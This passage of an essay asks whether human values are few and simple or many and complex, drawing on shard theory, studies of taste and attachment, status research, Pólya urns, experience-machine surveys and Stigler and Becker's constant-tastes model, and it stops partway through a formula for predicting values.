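Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed a recent version of the learning account while working on AI safety. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, gives the example of a friend's smile. Seeing the smile activates a person's reward system. The brain then strengthens whatever thoughts led up to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, and those thoughts become more likely in similar situations. After many such events, a lasting influence steers the person's decisions towards friendship. Pope and Turner call this influence a shard. In their theory, a person's values are a large collection of shards, each active only in some contexts.

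When several shards are active at once, each pushes for some plans and against others. In a child near a juice carton, one shard may favour plans that end in juice and another may favour plans that please a parent. Pope and Turner compare most shards to a bacterium or a thermostat, and don't think of shards as little people with their own plans. One reader pointed out that neuroscientists describe a similar competition in the brain of the lamprey, a primitive fish. Different regions put in "bids" for actions such as fleeing or mating, and a structure called the striatum lets the strongest bid through.

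Under the simple rule, the animal stores a forecast of reward, whereas in shard theory reward strengthens a way of thinking, and the resulting want may not refer to reward at all. A woman who cares about her friends wants to see them, and her friendship shard would give her no reason to accept a device that produced the same feeling without them. Shard theory also suggests a further answer to Allport's puzzle, which is that people may avoid choices they foresee would weaken what they now care about. A man might turn down a house in the mountains because he doesn't want to stop loving the sea.

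Much of this picture comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his division of the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem starts with almost no knowledge and learns over the animal's life, while the steering subsystem is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and reward signals that shape the learning. Byrnes has guessed that describing the inborn reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, and describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. He points out that humans have around 25,000 genes and 100 trillion connections between brain cells. A short rule could lay down many connections, so neither number measures description length, but the gap suggests that genes can't list an adult's wants one by one.

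In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compares shard theory with research on human learning and finds that its emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but objects that it leaves out top-down influences, which would make value learning less local than the theory implies. For example, someone who reads a book about farming may stop eating meat that week, both at home and in restaurants, before any of the new choices has been rewarded. Defenders could answer that the book appealed to an existing shard, such as concern for animals, but they would still need to explain how an argument can affect behavior in so many contexts at once.

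### What genes can specify

Turner argues separately that most values are learned, because genes cannot specify which brain cells will represent the concepts those values are about. An adult's idea of death depends on brain cells that took on this role through learning. These cells differ from person to person, and a small child may not have the idea yet. Genes therefore could not contain an instruction to connect those particular cells to fear. Turner draws the same conclusion about thoughts of one's family, being cheated and having low status.

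The senses are different, because the cells that carry signals from the eye are in much the same place in everyone. Genes could build a simple detector for cute faces, connect it to those cells and make it produce reward. Cook and Mineka's monkeys fit this account, since a visual system could detect a snake's shape before the animal knows what a snake is.

Turner doubts that genes could rely on concepts forming in roughly the same region in every brain. His reason is that people who are blind from birth organise their brains very differently, and their idea of a person probably sits somewhere else, yet they care about other people as much as anyone does. He allowed that evolution might have found a way round this problem, and at one point put the chance that genes reach several such concepts at about 8 per cent. He later lowered this to 3 per cent after learning about old debates over instinct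 in animals. Newly hatched chicks, for example, peck at once, which looks innate, but one researcher had traced the pecking to movements they make inside the egg.

Readers replied that Turner had looked for the connection in the wrong place. Long before animals had a large cortex, evolution had built systems that controlled hunger, temperature and responses to danger. The newer parts of the brain receive signals from these systems as bodily feelings and learn to predict those feelings. An idea that helps predict a feeling becomes linked to it. For example, someone who merely imagines a stranger with a knife can feel their heart speed up. Genes would then need to specify only which bodily states are good or bad, and learning would attach the right ideas to them. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it works for abstract ideas as well as for hunger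 and fear.

In another reply, a commenter drew an analogy with imprinting in chicks. A chick has a crude inborn detector for large moving things that stay nearby, which are normally its parents. The detector trains a more sophisticated circuit, which learns what the parents look like and then takes over. This method fails in unusual surroundings, and chicks have imprinted on humans and even gliders. The commenter thought that sexual attraction, jealousy and empathy develop in the same way from simple proxies, such as body shape, tone of voice and facial expression.

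Turner accepted that imprinting works like this, but he said it supported his position because the chick can see the proxy. He could not think of a proxy for being cheated that would be reliable enough to explain why people care so much about punishing cheats. Others suggested that genes could pick out a concept through rough examples. To find the idea of a tree, the brain could look for the cells that respond most strongly to a few stored, tree-like patterns. It could identify the idea of death as whatever comes after serious injury, resembles dreamless sleep and makes a lion harmless. Turner thought this was possible but unlikely, partly because several of these clues are themselves abstract.

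By the end of the exchange, almost everyone accepted that genes hardcode few adult values and influence many others indirectly. They still disagreed about whether an inborn proxy for a concept counts as access to it. The answer affects how many innate drives we should count. If jealousy, empathy and anger at cheats each need their own proxy, then people start life with many special mechanisms, even if every adult want also depends on learning.

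### The bottleneck argument

An essay from early 2026, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, argues that the list must be short. Its author thinks that evolution passed motivation through a small number of channels so that a small genetic change could alter one part of behaviour without disturbing the rest. The essay's main interest is in whether a machine could learn what people value by watching them. It uses a formula from Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for how many demonstrations are enough:

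m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k/δ).

Here k is the number of features that the person's rewards depend on, ε is the acceptable error, δ is the chance of failure, and γ is how much the future counts. The essay sets ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05. With γ = 0.99, which corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead, ten features require about 120 million demonstrations and 1,000 require about 21 billion. The author concludes that human values would be almost impossible to learn if they had many dimensions, and that we should be glad if they have few.

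The formula doesn't support a conclusion quite that strong, because it gives a number of demonstrations that is sure to be enough, and a learner might need far fewer. The difficulty of learning complicated values also doesn't show that people's values are simple. The essay does propose a test of its central claim. If values have about ten dimensions, a model that predicts people's choices should improve quickly over roughly the first 150 comparisons and slowly after that.

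A more basic objection is that something with few dimensions can still need a long description. Researchers have found that a single direction in a language model's internal activity can track how good or bad something is. One commenter replied that there is probably also a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. The number is useful only to a system that already knows what elephants are. Similarly, scores on Schwartz's circle are useful only to someone who already understands the values they measure.

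The commenter also argued that simple rewards need not produce simple values, because a lifetime of experience can add complexity, as the coin tosses did for the person with 100 random tastes. This works only if experience has a lasting effect on what people want.

### Carrots, chili and cloth mothers

Researchers can look for such marks in food preferences, because they can control what people taste. Julie Mennella and colleagues recruited 46 pregnant women who planned to breastfeed. One group drank carrot juice four days a week for three weeks late in pregnancy, another did so in the first two months of breastfeeding, and a third drank water instead. The researchers later filmed the babies eating cereal, before any of them had eaten carrots. Babies who had tasted the flavour in the womb or in breast milk made fewer unhappy faces over carrot-flavoured cereal than over plain cereal, while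 babies in the water group showed no such difference. Mothers in the pregnancy group also thought their babies enjoyed the carrot cereal more than the plain.

The random assignment of mothers makes this good evidence that early experience can shape a taste, but the effect was modest. The babies' intake showed a similar pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the study did not follow them to see whether they liked carrots as adults. Familiarity alone may also explain the effect, without any association between carrots and a reward.

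Chili is a harder case because people are born disliking it. In research published in 1980, Paul Rozin and Deborah Schiller studied chili eaters in a Mexican village and in the United States. They found that regular eaters lose too little sensitivity to the burn to explain why they come to like it. People who like chili enjoy the same sensation that puts others off, and many prefer it nearly as hot as they can stand. Village children began to like it after years of eating small amounts with their families. Rozin also reported that local dogs and pigs, which ate chili in scraps, did not come to prefer it, so pairing chili with a full stomach is evidently not enough to create a liking for it. Rozin and Schiller suggested two explanations that involve a reward besides food. People may enjoy a danger they know is harmless, as they do on a roller coaster, and the approval of other people probably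 helps.

Harry Harlow's experiments with infant monkeys support the same point about love. In work he described in 1958, Harlow separated newborn rhesus monkeys from their mothers and gave each of them two artificial mothers, one made of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. Four of the infants got their milk from the wire mother and four from the cloth mother. Both groups spent most of their time clinging to the cloth mother. Those that fed from the wire mother went to it for milk and then left, and when Harlow frightened them with a mechanical toy, they ran to the cloth mother. Many followers of Hull thought that babies become attached to their mothers because mothers feed them, but if that were so, these infants should have become attached to the wire mother.

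This is strong evidence against hunger as the source of attachment, and a serious problem for any theory that relies on a very short list of drives. It is less of a problem for learning accounts in general, because the comfort of touching something soft can itself be an inborn reward, and an infant can learn to love whatever provides it. Softness is also the kind of signal Turner thinks genes can use, since it comes straight from the skin. The monkeys accepted a cloth-covered cylinder as a mother, which suggests that the inborn part was as crude as a chick's detector for moving things.

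Infant monkeys needed more than softness. Those that grew up with only a cloth mother often could not mate normally as adults, and many of the females that had babies neglected or attacked them. Infants that had a cloth mother and also played with other young monkeys every day developed much better.

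## What people want once basic needs are met

Harlow's monkeys still needed comfort and playmates when they had all the milk they could drink, and well-fed people want far more than that. David Manheim's essay *Values weren't complex once* tries to explain why wants multiply once basic needs are easy to meet. He argues that scarcity makes everyone pursue the same few things. In abundance, many options satisfy the basic wants equally well, so people choose between them because of small differences and accidents, and their preferences diverge.

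### From scarcity to variety

Manheim starts from three basic desires: food, fighting and fornication. When food was scarce, people mostly wanted enough of it, but people who have plenty develop detailed preferences about flavour. Fighting was a way to win resources. Among people who already have them, it has become a contest for status, with elaborate signals of rank. Sex used to lead to children, but birth control and pornography now provide the pleasure without them, and sexual tastes have become much more varied. Manheim thinks something similar happened to morality. People used to avoid harming others to keep their cooperation, and this has grown into compassion for all of humanity and for animals.

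Suppose a village can choose among five meals, and each person needs 2,000 calories a day. If only one meal provides that much, nearly everyone will choose it, even people who dislike the taste. If all five do, hunger no longer gives the villagers a reason to prefer one, and their choices will spread across the five according to slight differences in taste or habit. A preference that settles a tie like this is one kind of secondary preference. A commenter on the essay compared this to a radio receiver that tunes itself. Each adjustment improves the signal until the receiver finds the station, and after that its adjustments only follow the noise.

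Manheim concludes that wealth may not reduce conflict as much as people hope, because people with fewer unmet needs find more to disagree about.

But the villagers' tastes may have been just as varied during the shortage, when hunger overrode them. Someone who eats turnips in a famine can still prefer peaches. Values were once simpler only if abundance creates new preferences rather than revealing existing ones, and we can't tell which happened from people behaving alike under scarcity.

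Another commenter objected that modern people want happiness, meaning and approval much as hunter-gatherers do. The commenter had mentioned a robot that destroys blue objects, and Manheim replied that when nothing blue is left, the robot's next priority is badly underspecified. That argument works for a robot with one aim. But if natural selection gave people many separate wants, as Yudkowsky argues, then someone who has eaten enough still wants to see friends and learn about things, so what they pursue next need not be an accident.

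### How an accident can grow

Accidents produce lasting differences only if they build on one another. If every choice were independent, like a coin toss, luck would average out over a lifetime. It doesn't average out in a Pólya urn, where each ball drawn is put back with another of the same color, so that early draws change the odds of later ones.

An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Two reds in a row therefore have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blues are equally likely, which leaves 1/3 for one of each.

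This pattern continues. Any particular sequence of n draws that contains k reds has the probability

k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!.

The red draws contribute 1 × 2 × … × k to the top of the fraction, the blue draws contribute 1 × 2 × … × (n − k), and the growing number of balls in the urn contributes 2 × 3 × … × (n + 1) to the bottom. Every sequence with k red draws therefore has probability k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!, whatever the order of the colours. There are n! / (k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the probability of drawing exactly k reds is 1/(n + 1). *The Pólya Urn* (2019) states that all configurations are equally probable.

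After ten draws, every count of reds from 0 to 10 has a probability of 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. Ten tosses of a fair coin give five heads 24.6 per cent of the time and no heads 0.1 per cent.

The two colours could stand for two equally good dishes, with each meal making a person more likely to order the same dish again. If a thousand identical people followed the urn's rule, some would end up nearly always ordering one dish and some nearly always the other, with the rest spread evenly in between. Neither the dishes nor the people would explain the difference. If everyone in a town copied everyone else, the town would share one urn, so its residents would all have the same leaning, and the next town might lean the other way.

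This is path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of earlier events. *The equalization probability of the Pólya urn* (2011) explains that the share of red balls eventually settles at a random level. The paper also gives a formula for the chance that the two colours will ever be equal in number. The chance that blue ever catches up is 1/4 if the first two draws are red, and 1/16 if the first four are.

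The urn can also represent scarcity. Suppose each red draw adds two red balls, while each blue draw adds one blue ball. Red's share will then approach 100 per cent, whatever happened early on. In a famine, the more filling dish has this kind of advantage, so everyone comes to prefer it. In this model, accidents have lasting effects only when the options are nearly equal, as Manheim says they are under abundance.

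Real tastes may not follow the urn's rule, because people get bored with a dish they have just eaten and become more likely to choose the other one. Only experiments can show how far early accidents persist. The small differences that break ties may not be accidents, either. The Minnesota study of twins raised apart suggests that genes help determine which hobby people take up when they have time for one.

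### Do basic wants run out?

Manheim's argument also requires that people can get enough of the basics. In 1857, the German statistician Ernst Engel studied the budgets of Belgian working families and found that poorer families spent a larger share on food. The share was about 71 per cent in the poorest group and 62 per cent in the most comfortable one. Economists have since found the same pattern, which they call Engel's law, in many countries.

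The law is about the share of spending that goes to food, not the amount. If a family spends 600 out of 1,000 on food when it is poor and 900 out of 2,000 when it is richer, the share falls from 60 to 45 per cent, even though the family spends 50 per cent more on food. Some of the extra money buys better-tasting food rather than more food, as Manheim would expect.

People want more than basic nourishment even when they don't have enough to eat. In the 1990s, Angus Deaton and Shankar Subramanian found that when rural households in the Indian state of Maharashtra had more to spend on food, only about half of the increase went on extra calories. The rest went on more expensive calories. Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo reported in 2007 that very poor households in Udaipur, also in India, typically spent about a tenth of their budgets on festivals, although many of them did not have enough to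 eat throughout the year.

There is also no obvious income at which people have had enough. Diener et al. (2010), in *Wealth and happiness across the world*, found that well-being rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, so going from $10,000 to $20,000 a year makes the same difference as going from $50,000 to $100,000. An extra $1,000 makes less difference at higher incomes, but still makes some. The relationship was moderately strong for how people rated their lives and much weaker for their positive and negative feelings.

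The psychologist Abraham Maslow gave the best-known account of what people want once their basic needs are met. In 1943 he arranged human needs in a hierarchy, from bodily needs through safety, love and esteem to self-actualisation, which means becoming what one is capable of being. He thought a need becomes prominent when the needs below it are largely met. As an illustration, he imagined an average citizen who has satisfied 85 per cent of their bodily needs, 50 per cent of their need for love and 10 per cent of their need for self-actualisation.

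On Maslow's account, people who have enough to eat next feel another specific need, rather than being left with equally strong desires and choosing among them by chance. He expected people to want very different things only at the top of his hierarchy, where one person might want to be an ideal mother and another to paint or excel at a sport. He attributed such differences largely to what each person is suited for.

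Louis Tay and Ed Diener tested Maslow's hierarchy of needs in 2011 with survey data from more than 60,000 people in 123 countries. The questions covered food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. Worldwide, meeting each need was associated with greater well-being. Basic needs had the strongest link with how people rated their lives, while social support and respect had the strongest links with positive feelings. Diener told the University of Illinois News Bureau that Maslow was "largely correct", but said people could report good relationships and self-actualisation even if their basic needs were not fully met.

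Tay and Diener also found that the benefit of meeting one need depended little on whether the others had been met. This is hard to reconcile with a strict hierarchy of needs, and with the idea that people develop complicated wants only after satisfying simple ones. But the survey can't establish whether meeting needs made people happier, because cheerful people may make friends more easily and notice more respect.

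### Status as the remaining want

One of Manheim's commenters agreed that satisfying material desires leaves people with more conflicting ones, but denied that these are noise. The commenter thought they are mostly desires for status, which are as basic and universal as the desire for food. They are hard to satisfy because status is a positional good, meaning that its value depends on having more of it than other people, and not everyone can be above average.

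Manheim replied that food preferences and sexual desires do not fit this account. He also thought accidents determine which activities carry prestige. The best tennis player, the best player of the video game Dota and the most cited researcher all have high positions, and people can put unlimited effort into reaching any of them. The commenter accepted that the prestige of tennis or Dota depends on such accidents, but asked why that should count as complexity in people's values. To the commenter, it looked more like one simple value that people satisfy wherever they can.

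We can use the test for intrinsic wants to decide whether someone values tennis in its own right. If she would quit as soon as people stopped admiring tennis players, she wants tennis only as a means to status. If she would keep playing, a description of her values has to include tennis as well, even if she first took it up to be admired.

The evidence that people want status is strong. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person receives from others who think that person can help them reach their goals. It distinguishes status from power, which works through control of resources or the threat of punishment, and from being liked. The paper calls a motive fundamental if satisfying it has lasting effects on well-being, it produces many kinds of behaviour, it does not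 derive from another motive, and it appears in people of every culture, age and personality.

They report that, in several kinds of group, people whose peers respected them more were happier, with an average standardised coefficient of 0.45. As business students moved from university to work, their happiness rose or fell with their standing. In experiments, imagining a conversation with someone of much lower standing raised people's reported well-being. In Tay and Diener's survey, feeling respected predicted positive and negative feelings better than meeting any other need did.

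The review is less convincing on whether people want status for its own sake. It mainly rules out one alternative, the need to belong, by showing that status predicts happiness even among people who feel equally accepted. But it also notes that high status brings influence and better access to scarce resources, and people might want it for those reasons. Respect also doesn't always depend on ranking above others. Tay and Diener asked whether people felt that others treated them with respect, and a whole society could answer yes. *Striving for superiority* addresses this more directly with an experiment in which the 226 participants felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it.

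Anderson and colleagues suggest that the outlets for status often have a purpose, although both Manheim and his critic assumed they were arbitrary. Sports teams admire athletic ability because it helps them win games, but it is less useful to engineers. Hunting skill brings status in many small traditional societies, as creativity does in a design firm. In one study, Americans who wanted their supervisors' admiration tried to seem competent, while people in Latin American countries tried harder to seem warm. None of this explains why one ball game is more popular than another in a given city, so chance may still determine which of several equally useful or useless activities brings status. Buss et al. (2020) write that researchers know relatively little about the exact criteria people use to grant status.

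### Can niches give everyone status?

Manheim suggested that status need not be zero-sum, because people can find niches. Someone who is much poorer than a billion others might be the best left-handed pitcher in a minor league. A critic replied that many small zero-sum contests still add up to zero. But another commenter pointed out that a winner who cares more about a contest than the losers do can gain more than the losers lose.

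Suppose Ann always beats Ben at tennis, and Ben always beats Ann at chess. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and each player's score is the sum of their results, weighted by how much they care about each game. If both give each game a weight of 0.5, each scores 0. If Ann gives tennis a weight of 0.9 and chess 0.1, and Ben does the opposite, each scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Both players are then satisfied, even though each game still has one winner and one loser.

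But status consists of other people's respect. Ben hardly cares about tennis, so he doesn't mind losing, but he is also unlikely to admire Ann for winning. She needs admirers who care about tennis but don't feel diminished by her success, such as spectators or teammates. A contest that matters only to her might give her satisfaction, but it would not give her status in Anderson and colleagues' sense.

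People seem to value their rank among the people around them. In studies that Anderson and colleagues describe, most participants would rather work in a high-status profession within a middling organisation than in a middling profession within a prestigious one. The economist Robert Frank noticed in 1985 that firms pay their most productive workers less than they contribute and their least productive workers more. He argued that the best workers accept lower pay in exchange for ranking above their colleagues. If he is right, the workers at the bottom are paid extra for ranking below them, so both groups can prefer the arrangement even though only one can have the higher rank.

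### Relative income and visible spending

Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, asked people at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices would be the same in both. According to Harvard Magazine, 48 per cent preferred the first world, where they would be poorer but ahead of everyone else. People cared more about their relative position in attractiveness, intelligence and praise from a supervisor, and least about it in holidays.

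Later surveys found a similar difference between goods that others can see and goods they can't. In a random sample described in the blog post *Mea Culpa*, Swedes cared a good deal about how their income and cars compared with other people's, but not about how their leisure or car safety compared. But Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman found in *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption* that people also care about having more holiday and insurance than others, and that the absolute quality of a car or house matters to them too.

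One objection to surveys about imaginary worlds is that people may not act on the preferences they state. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how researchers construct the survey, and that people's actual choices show more interest in real income than in relative income. Some recent experiments support part of that criticism. In *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025) ran five experiments on income, school grades and car safety with a total of 4,934 Americans. The choices about income varied the participant's own income, the average income in the country, and what other people believed the participant's income to be. When asked directly, participants on average preferred others to think they were poorer. When the researchers instead paid them for correctly predicting what most others would choose,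 their answers on average favored being thought richer.

Participants predicted that others would give up 0.259 per cent of their income for a 1 per cent rise in what people thought they earned. For someone on $50,000, that is about $130 a year to appear to earn $500 more. Bottan and colleagues estimate that being richer than others in private is at most 19.3 per cent as important as looking richer. They treat the predictions as a truer guide because people can admit to vanity in others more easily than in themselves. But participants may have overestimated other people's vanity. The study is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

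Data on people's actual lives also suggest that relative position matters to them. The economist Erzo Luttmer found that Americans with richer neighbours were less happy, and thought the most likely reason was that people compare what they consume with what their neighbours consume. In a draft paper based on the Gallup World Poll, Barrington-Leigh found that a person's income rank within a country explained life satisfaction better than the amount of income did, especially in richer countries. We would expect this if status matters more once people have met their basic needs. Concern for status still doesn't explain most of the variety in what people want, since two people who care equally about rank may have interests as different as opera and fishing.

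Visible spending is a more direct sign of status-seeking. The economist Thorstein Veblen introduced the term "conspicuous consumption" in 1899 for buying things mainly to display wealth. Among the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Amazon, men who earn more spend a larger share of their earnings on items such as watches and radios, according to research reviewed by Anderson and colleagues. Kerwin Charles, Erik Hurst and Nikolai Roussanov reported in 2009 that, among American households with similar incomes, those spent less on clothes, jewellery and cars when people of the same race in their state were richer. They argue that people in a poorer group have more to gain by showing that they are not poor themselves.

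Most spending data can't show whether someone bought an expensive watch for its status or its quality. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues avoided this problem by working with an Indonesian bank that offered platinum credit cards to its richer customers. The bank offered some customers the platinum card and others a plain-looking card with the same benefits. More people wanted the platinum card, and cardholders were especially likely to use it where others could see it. Since the benefits were identical, the extra demand must have come from what the card signalled.

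### Telling accident from status

Either accident or status could explain why tastes differ between groups. If one town loves tennis and a similar town loves handball, each may have drifted into its favourite by chance, as in the urn, or people in each may seek status through whichever game their neighbours admire. Private behaviour is a better way to tell the two explanations apart. A taste that serves only status should weaken when nobody is watching, while one that grew out of accident and habit should survive. Vladas Griskevicius and colleagues found such a drop for environmentally friendly products, which people who had been thinking about status chose less readily online than in a shop.

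Researchers could also follow people after an activity loses its prestige. Those who took it up for status should move to whatever their group admires next, while those who came to it by accident should mostly stay. Rising incomes would offer another test. On Manheim's account, preferences should become more varied in anything people have plenty of, including the breakfast they eat alone. If status explains the variety, most of the increase should be in things that other people can see or hear about.

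None of these tests would give a clear answer, because, as Allport argued, motives can become functionally autonomous, meaning that they persist after the original reason for them is gone. A boy who took up the guitar to impress his classmates may still play it alone at sixty. Removing the audience would then show that he now loves the guitar for its own sake, but not whether he first took it up for status or by accident. To find that out, researchers would have to follow him from the start.

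## Human values may be simpler than they look

Status is one candidate for a single want behind many different activities, and pleasure is a much older one. Psychological hedonists hold that people want pleasure and relief from pain for their own sake, and everything else as a means to them. The philosopher David Hume gave an example that fits this view. A man who is asked why he exercises will say that he wants to keep his health. He wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no further reason for hating pain. Hume did not think, however, that every such chain of reasons ends with the same want.

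### Pleasure and the experience machine

The clergyman Joseph Butler objected, in sermons he published in 1726, that many pleasures depend on a desire for something other than pleasure. A hungry man gets pleasure from food but not from a stone because he has an appetite for food. Similarly, a chess player enjoys winning because she wanted to win, and a father enjoys his son's recovery because he wanted his son to be well. They would not have felt these pleasures if they had wanted only pleasure.

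Not every pleasure works like this, since a warm bath or the smell of fresh bread can please someone who wanted neither. A hedonist can also accept that the father wants his son to be well, and say that the father came to want this because his son's company gave him pleasure. But a means to pleasure can become an end in itself, as Mill thought money did for the miser, so even if the father's desire began this way, that would not show that he now wants only pleasure.

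In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that separates pleasure from the things that usually produce it. It could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. In his 1989 version, users plug in for life and forget having done so. Everyone else can use a machine too, so nobody has to stay behind to help others. People who want only pleasure should accept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that philosophers have mostly used the example against the theory that only pleasure is good for people in itself. But a refusal also counts against psychological hedonism, the view that people ultimately want only pleasure, because the person is turning pleasure down.

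Most people do refuse. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) describes a survey in which 66 of 79 students chose reality, but some of their reasons had little to do with valuing reality. About a third of those who refused rejected part of the story, for instance by doubting that the machine would work as promised, and some said they had responsibilities to other people. About 9 per cent objected that coming out every two years, as the 1974 version required, would be depressing, a reason a hedonist could give.

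Felipe De Brigard suspected that status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, also made people favour whatever life they already had. In a 2010 study, De Brigard reversed Nozick's question by asking students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in a machine by mistake, and to choose whether to stay or unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 per cent chose to unplug when told nothing about their real lives, 13 per cent when told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

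De Brigard concluded that people value the life they know, whether or not it is real. The Monaco result fits this well, since half the students turned down a life that sounds real and luxurious. But 54 per cent were ready to leave their familiar life for an unknown one, which attachment to the status quo can't explain. The groups also had only 24 students each, so a result of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds that a dislike of risk may influence these choices.

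The students would also have lost everyone they knew by unplugging. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested how much that matters. Of 140 people who considered a machine like Nozick's, 58 per cent refused it. Only 32 per cent refused in another group of 101, who were told that their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own and would be out of reach either way. Much of the apparent desire for reality therefore seems to have been a desire to stay with particular people. This doesn't support hedonism, because the machine offered the pleasure of those people's company through improved copies, and many people still preferred the originals.

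Two experiments asked instead what would be best for a stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine. In Weijers's version, the stranger has been much happier in the machine, and 54.5 per cent of 82 people thought he should choose the machine. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose reality. Someone who thought only pleasure mattered should have been indifferent. Rowland's survey had no option for indifference, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a severe flaw. But the survey also asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference.

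When both lives are equally happy, choosing the real one means giving up no happiness, so even a slight preference for reality would produce this result. Rowland thinks many people value both pleasure and reality but give pleasure more weight, which would also explain why so few of De Brigard's students chose prison.

A hedonist can still say that people refuse the machine because the thought of entering it is unpleasant, much as people avoid the dentist. But this explanation works less well for Boris, whose choice doesn't threaten the person answering. To explain every case this way, the hedonist has to assume that every conscious preference for something else comes from an unconscious desire for pleasure.

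### Constant tastes and growing skill

Some economists have proposed a different kind of simplicity, in which behaviour varies but tastes do not. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They define price very broadly and try to explain all differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes.

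In Stigler and Becker's model, a household combines the things it buys with time and skill to produce what it really wants, which they call commodities. One commodity is prestige. Jewellery, large cars, furs and elaborate parties all help to produce it, so a woman who stops buying jewellery and starts giving parties may still want the same thing. On this view, advertising changes what people believe a product will do for them without changing their tastes.

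It is harder to explain a taste that seems to grow. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music people hear, the more they are likely to want. Stigler and Becker assume instead that a listener's desire for music appreciation, M, never changes, but that she gets better at producing it. In year j,

Mⱼ = M(tⱼ, Sⱼ)

Sⱼ = h(Mⱼ₋₁, Mⱼ₋₂, …, Eⱼ).

Here t is the time she spends on music, S is her skill as a listener, and E is the effect of her education. The second line means that her skill depends on how much music she has appreciated in earlier years. More time and more skill both increase her appreciation, and each hour adds more appreciation when she is more skilled.

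Suppose appreciation equals time multiplied by skill, and the listener could earn $20 an hour instead of listening to music. She starts with a skill of 1, so a unit of appreciation costs her one hour, or $20. She listens for two hours a week and gets two units. After some years, her skill has risen to 2, so an hour produces two units and each costs her $10. She consumes more appreciation because it has become cheaper, although her friends would say that she had developed a taste for music.

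Her listening time could go up or down. If she now wants three units a week, she needs only an hour and a half, but if she wants six, she needs three hours. She spends more time listening only if halving the price more than doubles the amount she wants, which economists call elastic demand. Stigler and Becker also subtract the value of what she learns from the price. If a unit of appreciation today will save her $4 worth of time later, the price for a beginner falls from $20 to $16. This gives young people an extra reason to spend time on music, but the reason weakens as they age because they have fewer years left to use the skill.

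Heroin works the other way in their model, because using it reduces the euphoria that later doses produce. Suppose a user gets ten units of euphoria from ten doses, and later each dose produces only half a unit. If she cuts back to eight units of euphoria, she needs 16 doses. She now takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, even though her taste for euphoria hasn't changed.

Stigler and Becker use similar reasoning to explain why older people are slower to adopt new customs. A grandmother has built up skills that suit the old ways and has fewer years left to benefit from learning new ones. She may therefore live very differently from her granddaughter even if they have identical tastes.

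Gene Callahan objected in Mises Daily in 2001 that Stigler and Becker had ruled out changes of taste by definition. People who liked chocolate ice cream last year and prefer vanilla this year would say their tastes had changed. Stigler and Becker can always say that these people's "consumption capital", meaning their acquired skill at enjoying what they consume, has changed instead. Nobody observes this skill directly, so it seems that some history of skill could fit any behaviour. Someone who learns to like chili, for example, might have become skilled at producing excitement from a burning mouth.

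Stigler and Becker reply that the model limits how people can respond to prices. If a woman has come to listen to more music with experience, her demand for music appreciation must be elastic, so a lasting rise in the price of music should make her listen much less. If a heroin user has come to take larger doses, his demand for euphoria must be inelastic, so a higher price should reduce his use only slightly. Saying only that their tastes have changed predicts neither response. Stigler and Becker add that economists could estimate these responses independently, from changes in the prices of the goods people use.

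But Stigler and Becker also suggest using price responses to decide which kind of habit someone has. If music lovers responded very little to prices, an economist could call music a harmful addiction, in which each concert makes the next one less rewarding. To rule this out, researchers would need evidence about the skill itself, such as whether experienced listeners get more from an hour of music than beginners do. *Demand*, a chapter on the economics of culture, cites an Italian survey by Favaro and Frateschi in which people who took part in musical activities listened to all kinds of music, while non-musicians listened selectively to popular music. Skill could explain the difference, but so could an earlier love of music that led some people to take up an instrument.

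Even if the model is right about music, constant tastes can still be complex. A household could want a thousand different commodities and never change how much it wants each one. The model also attributes much of the detail to people's skills rather than their tastes. Someone choosing a record for the listener would still need to know what she had learned to appreciate.

### Predicting one value from another

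A list of everything someone cares about includes both ends and means, so part of its length comes from the person's beliefs about what leads to what. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues on these grounds in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that human values are not irreducibly complex. He asks how an AI system could predict what people would want in situations they have never faced. He points out that people make such predictions easily. For example, he doesn't know Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten the cousin's health.

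He proposes a formula for the value that a person places on an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x).

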